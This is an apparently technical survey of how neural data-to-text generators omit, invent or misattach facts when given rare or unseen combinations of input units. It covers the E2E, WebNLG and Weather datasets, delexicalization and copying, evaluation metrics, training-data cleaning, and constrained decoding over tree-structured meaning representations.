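# How neural language generators fail on input combinations that are rare or absent in their training data

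## Structured inputs, and what makes a combination rare

Data-to-text generation is the task of producing text that states the content of a structured input, such as a few facts from a database or a dialogue system's plan for its next reply. Early systems relied on hand-written rules and templates. From about 2015, many researchers turned to neural networks, which learn the task from inputs paired with human-written texts. Their output is usually fluent, but its content is less reliable. Errors are especially likely when every part of an input is familiar from training but the parts have rarely or never occurred together. The network may then leave facts out, add facts, or attach a fact to the wrong thing. Compositional generalization is the ability to handle such inputs correctly.

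### Three forms of input

The general name for the structured input is a meaning representation, or MR. In its simplest form it is a flat list of attributes and values:

```
name = Loch Fyne;  eatType = restaurant;  food = French;
priceRange = less than £20;  familyFriendly = yes
```

One correct text is "Loch Fyne is a family-friendly French restaurant where a meal costs less than £20." Each attribute with its value is a unit, the smallest part that combines with others. This MR comes from the E2E dataset (Novikova, Dušek and Rieser, *The E2E Dataset*, 2017), which contains 50,602 crowd-written restaurant descriptions for 5,751 distinct MRs, each with three to eight attributes. The crowd workers saw the content as pictures and could skip attributes they thought unimportant, so the texts do not always match their MRs.

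A tree-shaped MR also fixes how the facts hang together. Its units sit inside dialogue acts such as INFORM or RECOMMEND, each worth roughly one clause, and discourse relations such as CONTRAST or JUSTIFY join the acts. Here is a planned reply to a user who has asked when it will next snow:

```
CONTRAST
    INFORM   location = Parker;  date = 29 September 2018;
             condition_not = snow
    INFORM   location = Parker;  date = 29 September 2018;
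             condition = heavy rain showers;  chance = very likely;
             cloud_coverage = partly cloudy
```

If the user asks on that same day, a correct text is "Parker won't get any snow, but heavy rain showers are very likely today and it will be partly cloudy." The place and date occur twice in the tree but once in the text, an ordinary case of ellipsis. A flat list would not specify which condition goes with which date, or whether to contrast any of them. The example comes from the Weather dataset of 33,493 replies, described in *Constrained Decoding for Neural NLG from Compositional Representations in Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2019). Balakrishnan, Rao and colleagues invented forecasts, turned them into trees by rule, and asked trained annotators to put the trees into words. The annotators also marked which words express which part of the tree.

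Facts from a database usually come as triples of subject, predicate and object, and here the unit is one triple:

```
(John E Blaha, occupation, fighter pilot)
(John E Blaha, birthPlace, San Antonio)
(John E Blaha, birthDate, 1942-08-26)
```

"John E Blaha, who worked as a fighter pilot, was born in San Antonio on 26 August 1942" states all three triples. Triples can also form chains, in which the object of one is the subject of the next. For example, an astronaut took part in a mission, and NASA operated that mission. *The WebNLG Challenge* (Gardent, Shimorina and colleagues, 2017) describes the standard collection, WebNLG, which pairs 25,298 texts with 9,674 distinct sets of one to seven triples from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia. About half of the test set covers categories that occur in training, such as astronauts and airports, and the other half covers five new ones,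 including politicians and celestial bodies.

### From input to text

These networks take one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produce another, so the structure first has to be turned into a string. Researchers usually write triples one after another, with a marker before each subject, predicate and object. A tree becomes a string of labelled opening brackets, contents and closing brackets. Balakrishnan and colleagues also sort the arguments inside each dialogue act alphabetically, to keep the order consistent across examples.

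Many systems then replace rare values with placeholders, a step known as delexicalization. The WebNLG baseline, for example, turns the triples (Bakso, country, Indonesia) and (Indonesia, leaderName, Jusuf Kalla) into (FOOD, country, COUNTRY) and (COUNTRY, leaderName, LEADERNAME), and uses the same placeholders in the training text. After generation, a program puts the names back. Inputs about different dishes can become identical after this replacement, which reduces the number of distinct inputs in a dataset.

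Training works on the text one token at a time. If X is the input string and y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the human text Y, the quantity to maximize is

```
log p(Y | X) = log p(y₁ | X) + log p(y₂ | y₁, X) + … + log p(y_T | y₁ … y_(T−1), X)
```

At each position, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token in the human text. After "John E Blaha was born in", for example, the target is "San". At test time there is no human text, so the network continues from its own output. The program picks a likely token, appends it, and repeats until the network produces an end marker. Often the program extends several candidate texts in parallel, which is called beam search.

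No term in that sum refers to facts, so none rewards stating the birthplace exactly once, and the network has to learn from the examples which phrase expresses which triple. Suppose that birthplaces and birth dates always occur together in training. A network that has learned "born in … on …" as one fixed phrase then scores just as well as a network that has learned two separable pieces. The difference shows only when a birthplace appears alone or with facts other than a birth date.

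### Five kinds of novelty

A test input can differ from the training data in several ways, and studies do not always keep them apart.

| What is new | The training data contains | The test input contains |
|---|---|---|
| A value | many birthplaces, but never San Antonio | Blaha's birthplace |
| A unit | no triple with the predicate almaMater | a triple naming someone's university |
| A combination | birthplace with birth date, and occupation with birth date | birthplace with occupation |
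| The size | sets of one or two triples | a set of seven triples |
| The domain | astronauts, airports and monuments | a politician |

Compositional generalization concerns new combinations of known units. It includes larger inputs, because a set of seven triples must be a new combination if no training input had more than two, though the generator also has to produce a longer text with more sentences. A new value is technically a new unit, but the wording around it rarely changes, and placeholders remove much of the difficulty. A generator can't handle a wholly new predicate by recombining known units, because no training text shows how to word it.

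The WebNLG test set mixes new values, new predicates and new combinations. It contains 300 distinct predicates, of which 108 appear in neither the training nor the development data. All 108 are in the half with new categories, where 841 of the 898 objects are also new. A system that does badly there may be failing on any of the three, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. The half with familiar categories comes much closer to testing combinations alone, since all of its 188 predicates occur in the training or development data.

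E2E is a milder case. According to *Transforming Multi-Conditioned Generation from Meaning Representation* (2021), the average MR has 5.52 attributes in the training set and 6.91 in the test set, so test inputs tend to be larger but use only the same eight attributes.

### Why no dataset covers the combinations

Suppose a database has 300 predicates. The number of different sets of three is

```
300 × 299 × 298 / (3 × 2 × 1) = 4,455,100
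```

and the number of sets of seven is about 40 trillion. The WebNLG 2017 training set has 18,101 examples. Many of those repeat the same predicates with other subjects and objects, and Xu, Titov and Lapata (2023), in *Compositional Generalization for Data-to-Text Generation*, found only 2,203 distinct combinations of predicates in it. Those range from one predicate to seven. Even if every one of them were a set of three, they would cover about one possible set in 2,000.

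This overstates the problem somewhat, because most of the 4.5 million sets are useless. Hardly anyone needs a text that combines the length of a runway with somebody's university. But the gap between possible and observed sets remains even within a single category. *Creating Training Corpora for NLG Micro-Planning* (Gardent, Shimorina and colleagues, 2017), which describes how WebNLG was built, reports 38 predicates and 546 distinct predicate sets of all sizes in the astronaut data. Thirty-eight predicates allow 8,436 sets of three and more than 12 million sets of seven. The 546 sets are also not a random sample, because the selection program favoured predicates that often occur next to each other in DBpedia. This makes for coherent texts but leaves few examples of unusual pairings.

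Adding examples helps only if they contain new combinations. E2E's 42,061 training texts describe only 4,862 distinct meaning representations. Gardent and colleagues found similar repetition in an earlier dataset on televisions, laptops, restaurants and hotels. It was more than twice the size of the WebNLG version they compared it with, yet had almost the same number of distinct attribute sets. Each set recurred 10.3 times on average, against 2.4 times in WebNLG. They argued that such repetition makes a dataset easier to learn from but harder to use for judging how well a system would handle unseen input.

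### What counts as the same input

All these counts depend on when two inputs are treated as the same, and definitions differ between papers. E2E is an extreme case. Novikova and colleagues made sure that no MR occurs in more than one of the training, validation and test sets, so every test input is new if attribute values are compared. If only attribute names are compared, probably very little of the test set is new, because eight attributes allow only 219 different sets of three or more, and thousands of training MRs could easily include nearly all of them.

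Two papers counted the distinct MRs in the Weather dataset's 25,390 training examples and got different totals. Balakrishnan and colleagues report 11,879. Mehta, Rao and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Compositional Generalization with Self-Training for Data-to-Text Generation*, a study of the pretrained language model T5, report 4,690. The gap seems to come from how they defined a distinct MR. Balakrishnan and colleagues replaced open-ended values such as temperatures, dates and cities with placeholders before comparing trees, but kept values like "light rain". Mehta and colleagues dropped every value and compared only the discourse relations, dialogue acts and argument names. Two replies that differ only in saying "light rain" or "sunny" therefore count as two MRs under the first definition and one under the second.

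The choice of definition affects how hard a test looks. Using their own definition, Balakrishnan and colleagues found that about 1,100 of the 3,121 test examples (35%) have an MR that never occurs in training. Ignoring the values can only lower that share.

For triples, the usual definition is coarser in another respect, because it ignores which subject each predicate belongs to. Xu and colleagues compare only sets of predicates, as does WebNLG. One input might give a person's birthplace, a city, and name that city's leader. Another might give the person's birthplace and name the leader of an unrelated country. The two inputs have the same predicates, so they count as one combination, although they call for quite different sentences. Readers therefore need to know what the researchers compared before they can interpret a performance figure for "unseen" inputs.

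### How outputs go wrong

Xu and colleagues print an output for these seven triples:

```
(Turkey, leaderName, Ahmet Davutoğlu)
(Turkey, capital, Ankara)
(Turkey, largestCity, Istanbul)
(Turkey, currency, Turkish lira)
(Atatürk Monument (Izmir), material, bronze)
(Atatürk Monument (Izmir), inaugurationDate, 1932-07-27)
(Atatürk Monument (Izmir), location, Turkey)
```

The generator was a T5 model whose training inputs had at most two triples. Its text describes the monument as made of bronze and places it "in istanbul, turkey, where ahmet davutoglu is the leader". (Xu and colleagues picked the example for display, so it illustrates the types of error and not how common they are.)

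An omission is input content that the text does not state. This text has four omissions. It leaves out the capital, the currency and the inauguration date, and it includes the word "istanbul" without stating that Istanbul is the country's largest city.

A hallucination is content in the text that the input does not support, such as the claim that the monument stands in Istanbul. This kind of hallucination is a misattached fact. The input mentions Istanbul as a fact about Turkey, but the generator applied it to the monument, which is in Izmir. Misattached facts are harder to catch than pure inventions because every word of them can be traced to the input. A text is faithful if it states everything in its input and nothing else.

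### How researchers score outputs

Reading thousands of outputs by hand takes a lot of work, so most results in this field rely on automatic scores. The oldest in common use is BLEU, which measures how many sequences of one to four words an output shares with one or more human reference texts. The input isn't used in the calculation, and Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues (2019) show in *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation* that a false output can score higher than a true one. Their reference text describes the musician Michael Dahlquist as a drummer in the Seattle band Silkworm. An output that puts him in the Grateful Dead, a Californian band, gets a BLEU of 0.79 because it shares more word sequences with the reference than an output that correctly calls him a drummer from Seattle, which gets 0.73. The references can also be wrong. *Impact of enriched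 meaning representations for language generation in dialogue tasks* (2026) reprints an E2E pair in which the MR specifies a cheap pub with English food, but the human text offers Tuscan beef for £10.50. A system that made the same mistake would score higher on BLEU than one that followed the MR.

Slot error rate instead measures errors in the attribute values. Mehta and colleagues define it as the share of outputs in which at least one value is wrong or missing; other papers count errors per attribute, so the figures are not interchangeable. The check is usually a search of the text for each value or for a list of known paraphrases. It works well in a small domain, but it does not test whether the text relates the values correctly. Had the Turkish example also mentioned Ankara, the lira and the date, the search would have found no error, even though the text still placed the monument in Istanbul.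 The search can also miss additions that correspond to no attribute, such as a restaurant "with full service".

Tree accuracy, which Balakrishnan and colleagues introduced with the Weather data, does test relations. The generator must output labelled brackets along with the words, and tree accuracy is the share of outputs whose brackets match the input tree, allowing for grouping and ellipsis. The reply about Parker would pass even though it names the town only once. But the measure ignores the words, so a generator can put the wrong value inside a correctly labelled bracket, or add a clause with no bracket around it, and still pass. For one model on E2E, tree accuracy was 99.25%, while human judges accepted 85.89% of the outputs as correct. Of 35 disagreements that Balakrishnan and colleagues examined, only seven were real model errors. Another 22 came from trees that lacked information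 found in the reference text, apparently because of noise in the automatic conversion of E2E to trees, and six came from confused annotators.

PARENT, the score that Dhingra and colleagues proposed, compares an output with both the reference and the input. For precision, a word sequence in the output earns full credit if the reference contains it. Otherwise it earns partial credit, which in the simplest version is the share of its words that occur in the input. Recall has two parts. One measures how much of the reference the output reproduces, giving little weight to material that the input does not support. The other measures how much of each input value appears in the output, in the right order. The final score combines precision and recall. On the Dahlquist example, PARENT reverses BLEU's ranking, giving 0.84 to the correct text about Seattle and 0.76 to the one about the Grateful Dead.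 But it still matches words, so it does not recognize paraphrases, and in the Turkish example "istanbul" earns full credit for precision because the word occurs somewhere in the input.

OK-percent, the last of the common scores, is meant to assess meaning. It comes from *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference* (Dušek and Kasner, 2020) and uses a neural model trained to decide whether one text follows from another. A template first turns each input fact into a plain sentence. The program then finds omissions by checking whether each fact follows from the generated text, and hallucinations by checking whether the generated text follows from all the facts together. In the paper's example, the facts are that Blue Spice is a pub and that it is by the riverside, and the output is "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area." The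 model gives a probability of 0.97 that the riverside fact follows from the text but only 0.04 that the pub fact does, so the pub is an omission. It gives a probability of 0.11 that the text follows from the two facts, because neither mentions children. OK-percent is the percentage of outputs that pass every check.

On E2E outputs these verdicts agreed with a carefully hand-written checking script 93% of the time. Agreement with crowd workers' ratings on WebNLG was lower, a little over 75%, but when Dušek and Kasner reviewed 100 of the disagreements, they judged their own metric correct in 42. Its known mistakes include rejecting "cheap" as a rendering of "less than £20" and accepting "high restaurant" for a restaurant with high prices. It also handles the uniform phrasing of machines better than the varied phrasing of people. It matched expert labels on 97.8% of one system's outputs, but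 on 70% of human-written E2E texts. Because one failed check is enough to fail a text, a text that drops one triple out of seven counts the same as the Turkish example, which dropped four and moved a monument to another city.

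## The first neural generators: rare values and faulty training texts, 2015 to 2019

Rule-based generators seldom got the facts wrong, but people had to write new rules for every domain. Many statistical systems reduced that work but required people to mark which words in each training text expressed which part of the input. Neural networks seemed to offer a way to avoid both tasks. In *Semantically Conditioned LSTM-based Natural Language Generation for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Wen, Gašić and colleagues (2015) trained a generator using only inputs paired with texts. It learned to arrange and word the content in one process, "without any heuristics or handcrafting". They also criticized systems that match inputs to stored templates for handling unseen combinations badly.

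### Learning from pairs alone

A recurrent network handles a text one token at a time and keeps a vector of numbers, its state, that summarizes the text so far. Wen and colleagues used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a type that retains information over longer stretches. Their generator also carries a second vector, d, which represents the input and has an entry for each attribute value. At every step t, the network computes a factor between 0 and 1 for each entry and multiplies:

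```
d_t = r_t × d_(t−1)
```

Once the text has mentioned the area, for instance, its factor should drop towards 0 so that the area stops influencing the next words. Training penalizes anything left in d at the end, which discourages omissions.

The training data were crowd-written replies, about 5,000 on San Francisco restaurants and about 5,000 on hotels. On restaurants, a plain LSTM omitted or repeated 1.79% of the attribute values, compared with 0.62% for the version with the extra vector and 0.46% for a two-layer version.

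These low figures are weak evidence about unseen combinations. With most values removed, the restaurant replies had only 248 distinct inputs, or about 20 replies per input, so most test inputs probably had close copies in the training data. In *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation*, the final report on a competition that used the E2E data, Dušek, Novikova and Rieser (2019) point to this overlap as a difference between the San Francisco data and their own.

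By the time of that competition, most teams had moved to the encoder-decoder with attention, a design from machine translation. One recurrent network, the encoder, reads the input string and stores a state hᵢ for each token. Another, the decoder, writes the text. Before each new word, the decoder gives every input position a weight aᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1, and computes a weighted average:

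```
context = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + a_n h_n
```

The next word depends on this average and the decoder's state. Ideally, the weights concentrate on the price range when the text is about to mention the price. But the basic design doesn't ensure that each attribute receives attention exactly once, so the text can omit an attribute.

Twelve of the 20 main systems in the competition were encoder-decoders, including the winner. Dušek, Novikova and Rieser found that the plain ones often failed to express the input correctly. Two encoder-decoders averaged 16 and 17 tokens per output, compared with about 24 in the human texts, which suggests that they dropped content. Most teams therefore added a check, usually a reranker. With a reranker, the generator produces several candidate texts, a separate classifier estimates which attributes each candidate mentions, and the program penalizes candidates that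 do not match the input.

### Placeholders and copying

Rare values were a more immediate obstacle. A network can hardly learn when to write "Bakewell pudding" from one or two examples, and it cannot produce a word at all if the word is missing from its vocabulary. Delexicalization keeps such values away from the network. Take a simplified pair from E2E:

```
input   name = The Cricketers;  food = Chinese;  near = The Portland Arms
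text    The Cricketers serves Chinese food near The Portland Arms.
```

Before training, a program looks for each rare value in the text and replaces it on both sides:

```
input   name = NAME;  food = Chinese;  near = NEAR
text    NAME serves Chinese food near NEAR.
```

The network trains only on pairs in which placeholders replace the names, so it learns the same pattern from all examples that differ only in names. For a new restaurant, the program stores which name belongs to each placeholder and puts the names back into the finished sentence.

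Replacing values with placeholders depends on finding each value in the text. That is easy for E2E's restaurant names, which writers nearly always repeat letter for letter. It is harder in WebNLG, where the input may contain "USA" but the text "the United States of America". In the WebNLG baseline, the object "noodle" did not match "noodles", so the word stayed in the training text. Gardent and colleagues report that the replacement cut distinct tokens from 2,703 to 1,300 in the inputs, but only from 5,374 to 5,013 in the texts. Placeholders also hide grammatical information, such as whether a name needs "a" or "an" before it.

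Copying leaves the names in place and gives the decoder a way to reproduce them. At each step, the network computes a number g between 0 and 1, which divides the probability between its ordinary vocabulary and the tokens of the input. The probability of writing word w is

```
P(w) = g × P_vocab(w) + (1 − g) × (sum of aᵢ over input positions that hold w)
```

Suppose the restaurant is called Cocum, a name outside the vocabulary, and 80% of the attention falls on it. If g is 0.3, Cocum gets a probability of 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. A familiar name with a vocabulary probability of 0.9 gets 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, so Cocum is more likely. If g is 0.8, Cocum gets 0.16 and the familiar name gets 0.72. Copying needs no matching program, but it works only if the network has learned to set g and the attention weights correctly for a name it may never have encountered.

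### Comparing the two devices

In *Handling Rare Items in Data-to-Text Generation*, Shimorina and Gardent (2018) compared four versions of an LSTM encoder-decoder: one with copying, one with placeholders, one with both, and one with neither. The versions with copying also kept a record of past attention to reduce repetition and omission. They trained and tested the models on E2E and a later, larger release of WebNLG, and split each dataset into training and test data in two ways.

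The ordinary division only prevents a whole input from occurring in both the training and test data. A test input of three triples must be a new combination, but every triple in it may have appeared in training. Aharoni and Goldberg (2018), in *Split and Rephrase*, had shown the danger of such overlap on the related task of breaking complex sentences into simple ones. Encoder-decoders scored well on the original division without having learned the task, and failed badly once a new division removed the overlap. Shimorina and Gardent attribute the failure to memorization, in which the network learns to associate an entity with certain facts and writes those facts whatever the input contains.

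In their stricter division of WebNLG, no test triple occurs in the training data, although its predicate may occur there with another subject or object. For E2E, they reserved four restaurant names for the test set. One judge then checked the outputs for inputs that the two test sets shared, 40 from E2E and 44 from WebNLG. The table gives the percentage of input items (attribute values in E2E; subjects, predicates and objects in WebNLG) that the outputs expressed correctly.

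| Generator | E2E, ordinary | E2E, stricter | WebNLG, ordinary | WebNLG, stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither device | 81.7 | 72.0 | 69.3 | 10.0 |
| Copying | 95.7 | 82.8 | 83.3 | 41.1 |
| Placeholders | 96.2 | 95.7 | 83.7 | 70.0 |
| Both | 96.8 | 94.1 | 87.0 | 76.7 |

The two devices look about equally good on the ordinary division, and copying even had the best BLEU score on WebNLG, 0.61 against 0.56 for placeholders. They differ on the stricter division. Given a coffee shop called Cocum near The Rice Boat, the copying network wrote "Near The Rice Boat there is a coffee shop called Fitzbillies". Cocum never appeared in the training data, while Fitzbillies appeared in 2,371 examples. A plausible explanation, based on the formula above, is that such a common name can have a very high vocabulary probability, and the network was never trained to direct attention to Cocum or lower g for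 it, but Shimorina and Gardent did not inspect these internal values to confirm it. Placeholders avoid this error because a program restores the name, which is also why the stricter division of E2E barely affected them.

The outputs for 108 St Georges Terrace, a building with 50 floors completed in 1988, show the memorization clearly. With neither device and the ordinary division, the network wrote "108 St Georges Terrace cost 120 million Australian dollars," although the input gave no cost. With the stricter division, the same kind of network produced a sentence about the coach of the Democratic Party. Both versions with placeholders gave the correct number of floors and completion date under either division.

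With placeholders, the score still fell 14 points on the stricter WebNLG division. Unseen combinations may explain part of that drop, but so may names that the matching program missed or predicates that were absent from training, since the division allowed test predicates to appear in training but did not guarantee it. The judged sample is small, but the automatic count of slot errors over the full test sets also rose, from 34.9% to 50.5%.

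Only 2.5% of E2E's inputs have three attributes, the minimum, but most of the added facts in the judged E2E outputs occurred with these short inputs. When Shimorina and Gardent tried inputs with two attributes, which E2E does not contain, all eight E2E models tended to write texts with three or four. Neither copying nor placeholders helped, although these inputs contained no new values or attributes.

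### New domains in the WebNLG challenge

The WebNLG challenge of 2017 tested a larger change, the step to new categories with their unknown predicates. Six teams entered eight systems, and Gardent and colleagues added their neural baseline. These are the BLEU scores of six of the nine:

| System | Method | Familiar categories | New categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | neural, words split into smaller pieces | 60.59 | 10.53 |
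| Melbourne | neural, general placeholders | 54.52 | 33.27 |
| Tilburg SMT | statistical translation, placeholders | 54.29 | 29.88 |
| Baseline | neural, placeholders named after category and predicate | 52.39 | 6.13 |
| PKUWriter | neural, with hand-written rules as a fallback | 51.23 | 25.36 |
| UPF-FORGe | hand-written templates and grammar | 40.88 | 35.70 |

ADAPT, the best system on familiar categories, scored five sixths lower on new ones. Instead of using placeholders, it broke rare words into pieces from which it could in principle spell any name, but this did not help it much with unfamiliar input.

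The baseline did use placeholders and fell even further, probably because its labels came from categories and predicates, so an input about a politician contained placeholders that were new to the network. Melbourne used general labels such as ENTITY-1, adding a type such as PERSON where one was available, and it split predicate names into ordinary words, turning "floorArea" into "floor area". Its network could therefore receive familiar symbols even when the category was unfamiliar.

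UPF-FORGe lost the least, but its team had written templates for the predicates in the evaluation data as well. Castro Ferreira, van der Lee and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural data-to-text generation* that it had, in effect, no unseen domain. They compared networks that go straight from triples to text with pipelines that order the triples, group them into sentences, choose the wording and insert the names in separate steps. A direct network of gated recurrent units, a simpler relative of the LSTM, fell from 57.20 BLEU on familiar domains to 6.25 on new ones. The corresponding pipeline fell from 55.75 to 38.55.

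One of their examples has four triples about the singer Ace Wilder, two of which use predicates seen in training, birthplace and occupation. The pipeline wrote "Ace Wilder, born in Sweden, performs as Songwriter", which omits her birth year and her background as a solo singer but adds no unsupported facts. For the same input, a direct Transformer network, which processes the whole input at once instead of token by token, wrote "Test pilot Elliot See was born in Dallas and died in St. Louis." Astronauts are one of the training categories, so the familiar predicates apparently led the network to reproduce an astronaut's biography from the training data.

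Splitting the task into separate steps did not make the networks themselves generalize to new domains, however. The recurrent network that ordered the triples matched a human ordering for 56% of inputs in familiar domains but only 10% in new ones, where a random order matched 35%. Some of the pipeline's advantage probably came from a simple rule that copied unseen names from the input.

Low scores on new domains are weak evidence of how systems handle new combinations, because those domains also contain unknown predicates. For this reason, Moryossef, Goldberg and Dagan (2019), in *Step-by-Step*, considered the familiar half the more relevant test and called a mix of known relations "enough of a challenge". But a system can get a high BLEU score there and still leave out facts. When Castro Ferreira and colleagues examined 75 outputs per system by hand, drawn from both halves, the direct networks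 had expressed every input triple in only 47% and 39% of their outputs.

### Cleaning the training texts

A generator may also leave facts out because the people who wrote its training texts did. In a random sample of 50 E2E pairs, Dušek, Novikova and Rieser found 11 with missing content and nine with added content. One input describes Cotto as a riverside coffee shop with English food, a low price, a low rating and a location near The Portland Arms. A worker's text for it reads "Cotto is a cheap coffee shop with one-star located near The Portland Arms", which omits the food and the riverside. Training on this pair rewards a network for omitting both.

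Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019), in *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, measured how much such pairs matter. They kept the human texts and corrected the inputs, using a script that searched each text for phrases expressing attribute values and rewrote the MR to match. This removed the food and area from the Cotto MR. By the script's count, errors in the original training set amounted to 17.7% of the attribute values, though a manual check of 200 corrected pairs found that 39 still contained a mistake. They also removed training pairs whose corrected inputs overlapped with the test set, which left 33,525 of the 42,061 texts.

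They then trained TGen, an LSTM encoder-decoder with attention, on the original and the cleaned data, and averaged the results over five runs. Slot error rate here is the number of missing, added and wrong values divided by the number of values in the input. On the original test set it changed as follows:

| TGen version | Original training data | Cleaned training data |
|---|---|---|
| Without reranker | 15.94% | 0.97% |
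| With reranker | 4.27% | 0.12% |

Cleaning alone therefore reduced errors more than the reranker alone, and combining the two nearly eliminated them. Fluency fell slightly at most. With the reranker, BLEU went from 66.41 to 66.24. Cleaning helped the generator of Wen and colleagues much less. When it was retrained on E2E, its error rate fell only from 31.51% to 29.37%, perhaps because it relies on placeholders for more of the values than this setup provided.

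Most errors were omissions, with missing values accounting for 4.11 points of TGen's 4.27% error rate. In a manual check of 100 outputs from the system trained on the original data, the researchers found 22 missing values and no added or wrong ones. Outputs from the system trained on cleaned data had none of these errors. Correcting only the inputs whose texts left something out reduced the error rate to 0.53%, while correcting only those whose texts added something left it at 3.09%. These results are for E2E, where the test inputs are long and many contain all eight attributes. On new WebNLG domains, invented facts were also a serious problem, as in the example of the test pilot from Dallas.

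Rewriting the MRs also raised the number of distinct training inputs from 4,862 to 8,362, so the network had more varied combinations to learn from as well as more accurate ones. Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser attributed the gain to accuracy because it persisted on a cleaned test set whose inputs were equally varied. That argument is not decisive, since the cleaned training set was still more varied than the original. They left separating the effects of accuracy and variety to future work.

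### Errors that clean data leave in place

One of their own results suggests that noise does not explain all the errors. The cleaned test set has the same human texts as the original, but 1,358 distinct inputs instead of 630. When TGen with the reranker was trained on cleaned data, its error rate was 0.12% on the original inputs and 0.87% on the more varied ones. The second rate is still low, but it is about seven times the first, even though the training data was the same.

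Shimorina and Gardent's results provide a stronger argument. Their two ways of dividing WebNLG into training and test sets use the same collection of texts, so the training data should be about equally noisy in both. From one division to the other, the share of correctly expressed items fell from 87% to 77% for their best generator and from 69% to 10% for the plain one. Faulty texts cannot explain a drop that comes from moving examples between the training and test sets.

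Cleaning E2E also could not have shown how generators handle unseen combinations, because its training inputs probably already cover most sets of attribute names. Correcting the texts adds no examples of combinations missing from the data. None of these experiments trained a generator on clean texts and then tested it on new combinations of units that had all appeared in the training data.

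## Tree-structured inputs and constrained decoding, 2019

A text can be unusual in how it relates its facts as well as in which facts it states. Flat meaning representations do not record these relations. One E2E input describes JJ's Pub as a restaurant that is near the Crowne Plaza Hotel, is not family-friendly, and has a rating of 5 out of 5. One crowd worker joined the last two facts with "but", and another put them in separate sentences. Both texts are correct, and the input does not indicate which one the network should produce. Since most E2E texts contain no contrast, a generator that picks the most likely wording will rarely express contrast.

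Balakrishnan and colleagues searched the outputs of the systems in the E2E competition. Only 43 of 10,080 (0.4%) contained a contrastive word, not counting another 86 from a template-based system, although about 300 test samples called for one. They calculated that 14 systems using contrast as often as people did would have produced 4,200 cases. That figure is probably too high, because the 300 samples appear to be human texts, and each system wrote only one text for a meaning representation that had several human ones. Reed, Oraby and Walker (2018), in *Can Neural Generators for Dialogue Learn Sentence Planning and Discourse Structuring?*, counted 1,956 uses of "but" as a contrast in about 50,000 E2E texts, or 4%. At that rate, 10,080 outputs would contain about 400, which is still far more than the systems produced.

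Producing more contrasts at random wouldn't solve the problem, because whether a contrast makes sense depends on the user. Someone looking for a restaurant without children would find "not family-friendly, but highly rated" incoherent. The dialogue system may know what the user prefers, but a flat meaning representation gives it no way to request or rule out a contrast.

### Asking for a structure with one token

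Reed and colleagues added a token to the flat input to specify whether the text should contain a contrast. They trained TGen on about 21,000 texts, a third of them contrastive, and tested it on 500 E2E inputs that each had a favourable and an unfavourable value. The network attempted a contrast in 13 outputs without the token and in 422 with it, and 75% of those 422 were correct.

They also tested an unseen combination more cleanly than the experiments on rare values and faulty texts allowed. A rule-based program wrote 63,690 training texts about restaurants whose price and rating could each be low, average or high. Whenever the two values were equal, the text merged them, as in "low rating and cost". The training inputs included high prices with low ratings and high ratings with low prices, but none had both a high price and a high rating. That combination appeared in 288 of the 408 test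 inputs.

| Extra token in the input | Correct on all 408 inputs | Correct on the unseen high–high pair |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 0% |
| Whether to merge the values | 99% | 98% |
| Which value to merge | 36% | 9% |

The first row implies that the network handled nearly all of the 120 other inputs correctly, but it failed on every input with the new pair, producing phrases like "high cost and cost". Neither faulty training texts nor unfamiliar values can explain this.

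The token that specifies only whether to merge nearly removed the problem, but it also meant the network no longer had to detect that the values were equal. The poor result for the more specific token surprised Reed and colleagues. One likely reason is that its setting for "high" never occurred in training, so the token itself was new to the network.

### Putting the relations into a tree

A token can request a contrast but not specify which facts to contrast. Balakrishnan and colleagues therefore went back to trees of dialogue acts and discourse relations, which rule-based generators had used. Inside each act are its arguments, such as a rating or a date, and an argument can have parts of its own, such as a weekday and a month. Besides CONTRAST, the relations are JOIN, which groups acts, and JUSTIFY, which links a recommendation to its reason, such as advice to leave a raincoat at home because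 the day will be sunny. The contrastive text about JJ's Pub has this tree:

```
CONTRAST
    INFORM   name = JJ's Pub;  familyFriendly = no
    INFORM   rating = 5 out of 5
INFORM       eatType = restaurant;  near = Crowne Plaza Hotel
```

The tree marks the contrast explicitly for the generator, but it also makes the space of possible inputs much larger. The same arguments can appear in different acts, and a relation can contain other relations. Many of these arrangements are rare even in a large dataset. Only 104 replies in the Weather data have more than two discourse relations. Balakrishnan and colleagues converted E2E to trees automatically, partly with a parser that looked for "but", and 2,237 of its about 51,000 examples (4.3%) contain a CONTRAST.

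The generator was an ordinary LSTM encoder-decoder with attention. It output labelled brackets along with the words, so a program could compare the brackets with the input during generation. Constrained decoding relies on this comparison.

### Checking each bracket

The program checks only tokens that open or close a bracket or end the text. Ordinary words always pass.

The network can open a bracket only if the bracket's label matches a child of the current node in the input tree. Inside an INFORM act, for instance, it can open only that act's arguments. It also can't open the same node twice. These rules block repeated arguments and any added content that has its own label.

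When the network tries to close a bracket, the program checks that the text has covered all children of that node. It runs the same check at the end of the text. If a child is missing, the program normally blocks the closing bracket, so the network has to continue until it has expressed that child.

Ellipsis needs an exception to this rule. Before generation, the program groups nodes that have the same value. A node can then be left out of the text if another node in its group appears there. In the reply about snow in Parker, both INFORM acts contain the place and the date. The first act mentions Parker and the snow, and can close without the date because the second act has the same one. The second act mentions "today" and can close without the place because the place is already in the first.

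A small example from Balakrishnan and colleagues, with shortened labels, shows how the rules work together:

```
input      [INFORM [name]] [CONTRAST [price_expensive] [rating_high]]

output 1   [INFORM [name NAME] is]
           [CONTRAST [price_expensive expensive] but [rating_high highly rated]]

output 2   [INFORM [name NAME] is]
           [CONTRAST [rating_high highly rated] but [price_expensive expensive]]

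output 3   [INFORM [name NAME] is [rating_high highly rated]
           and [price_expensive expensive]]
```

The first two outputs are valid because the children of a CONTRAST, unlike those of a JOIN, can come in either order. Output 3 states the same facts, so its slot error count would be zero. But the program stops it at the bracket that opens the rating, because the INFORM act in the input has only one child, the name. Even without that error, the program would not have let the text end where it does, because the CONTRAST is missing.

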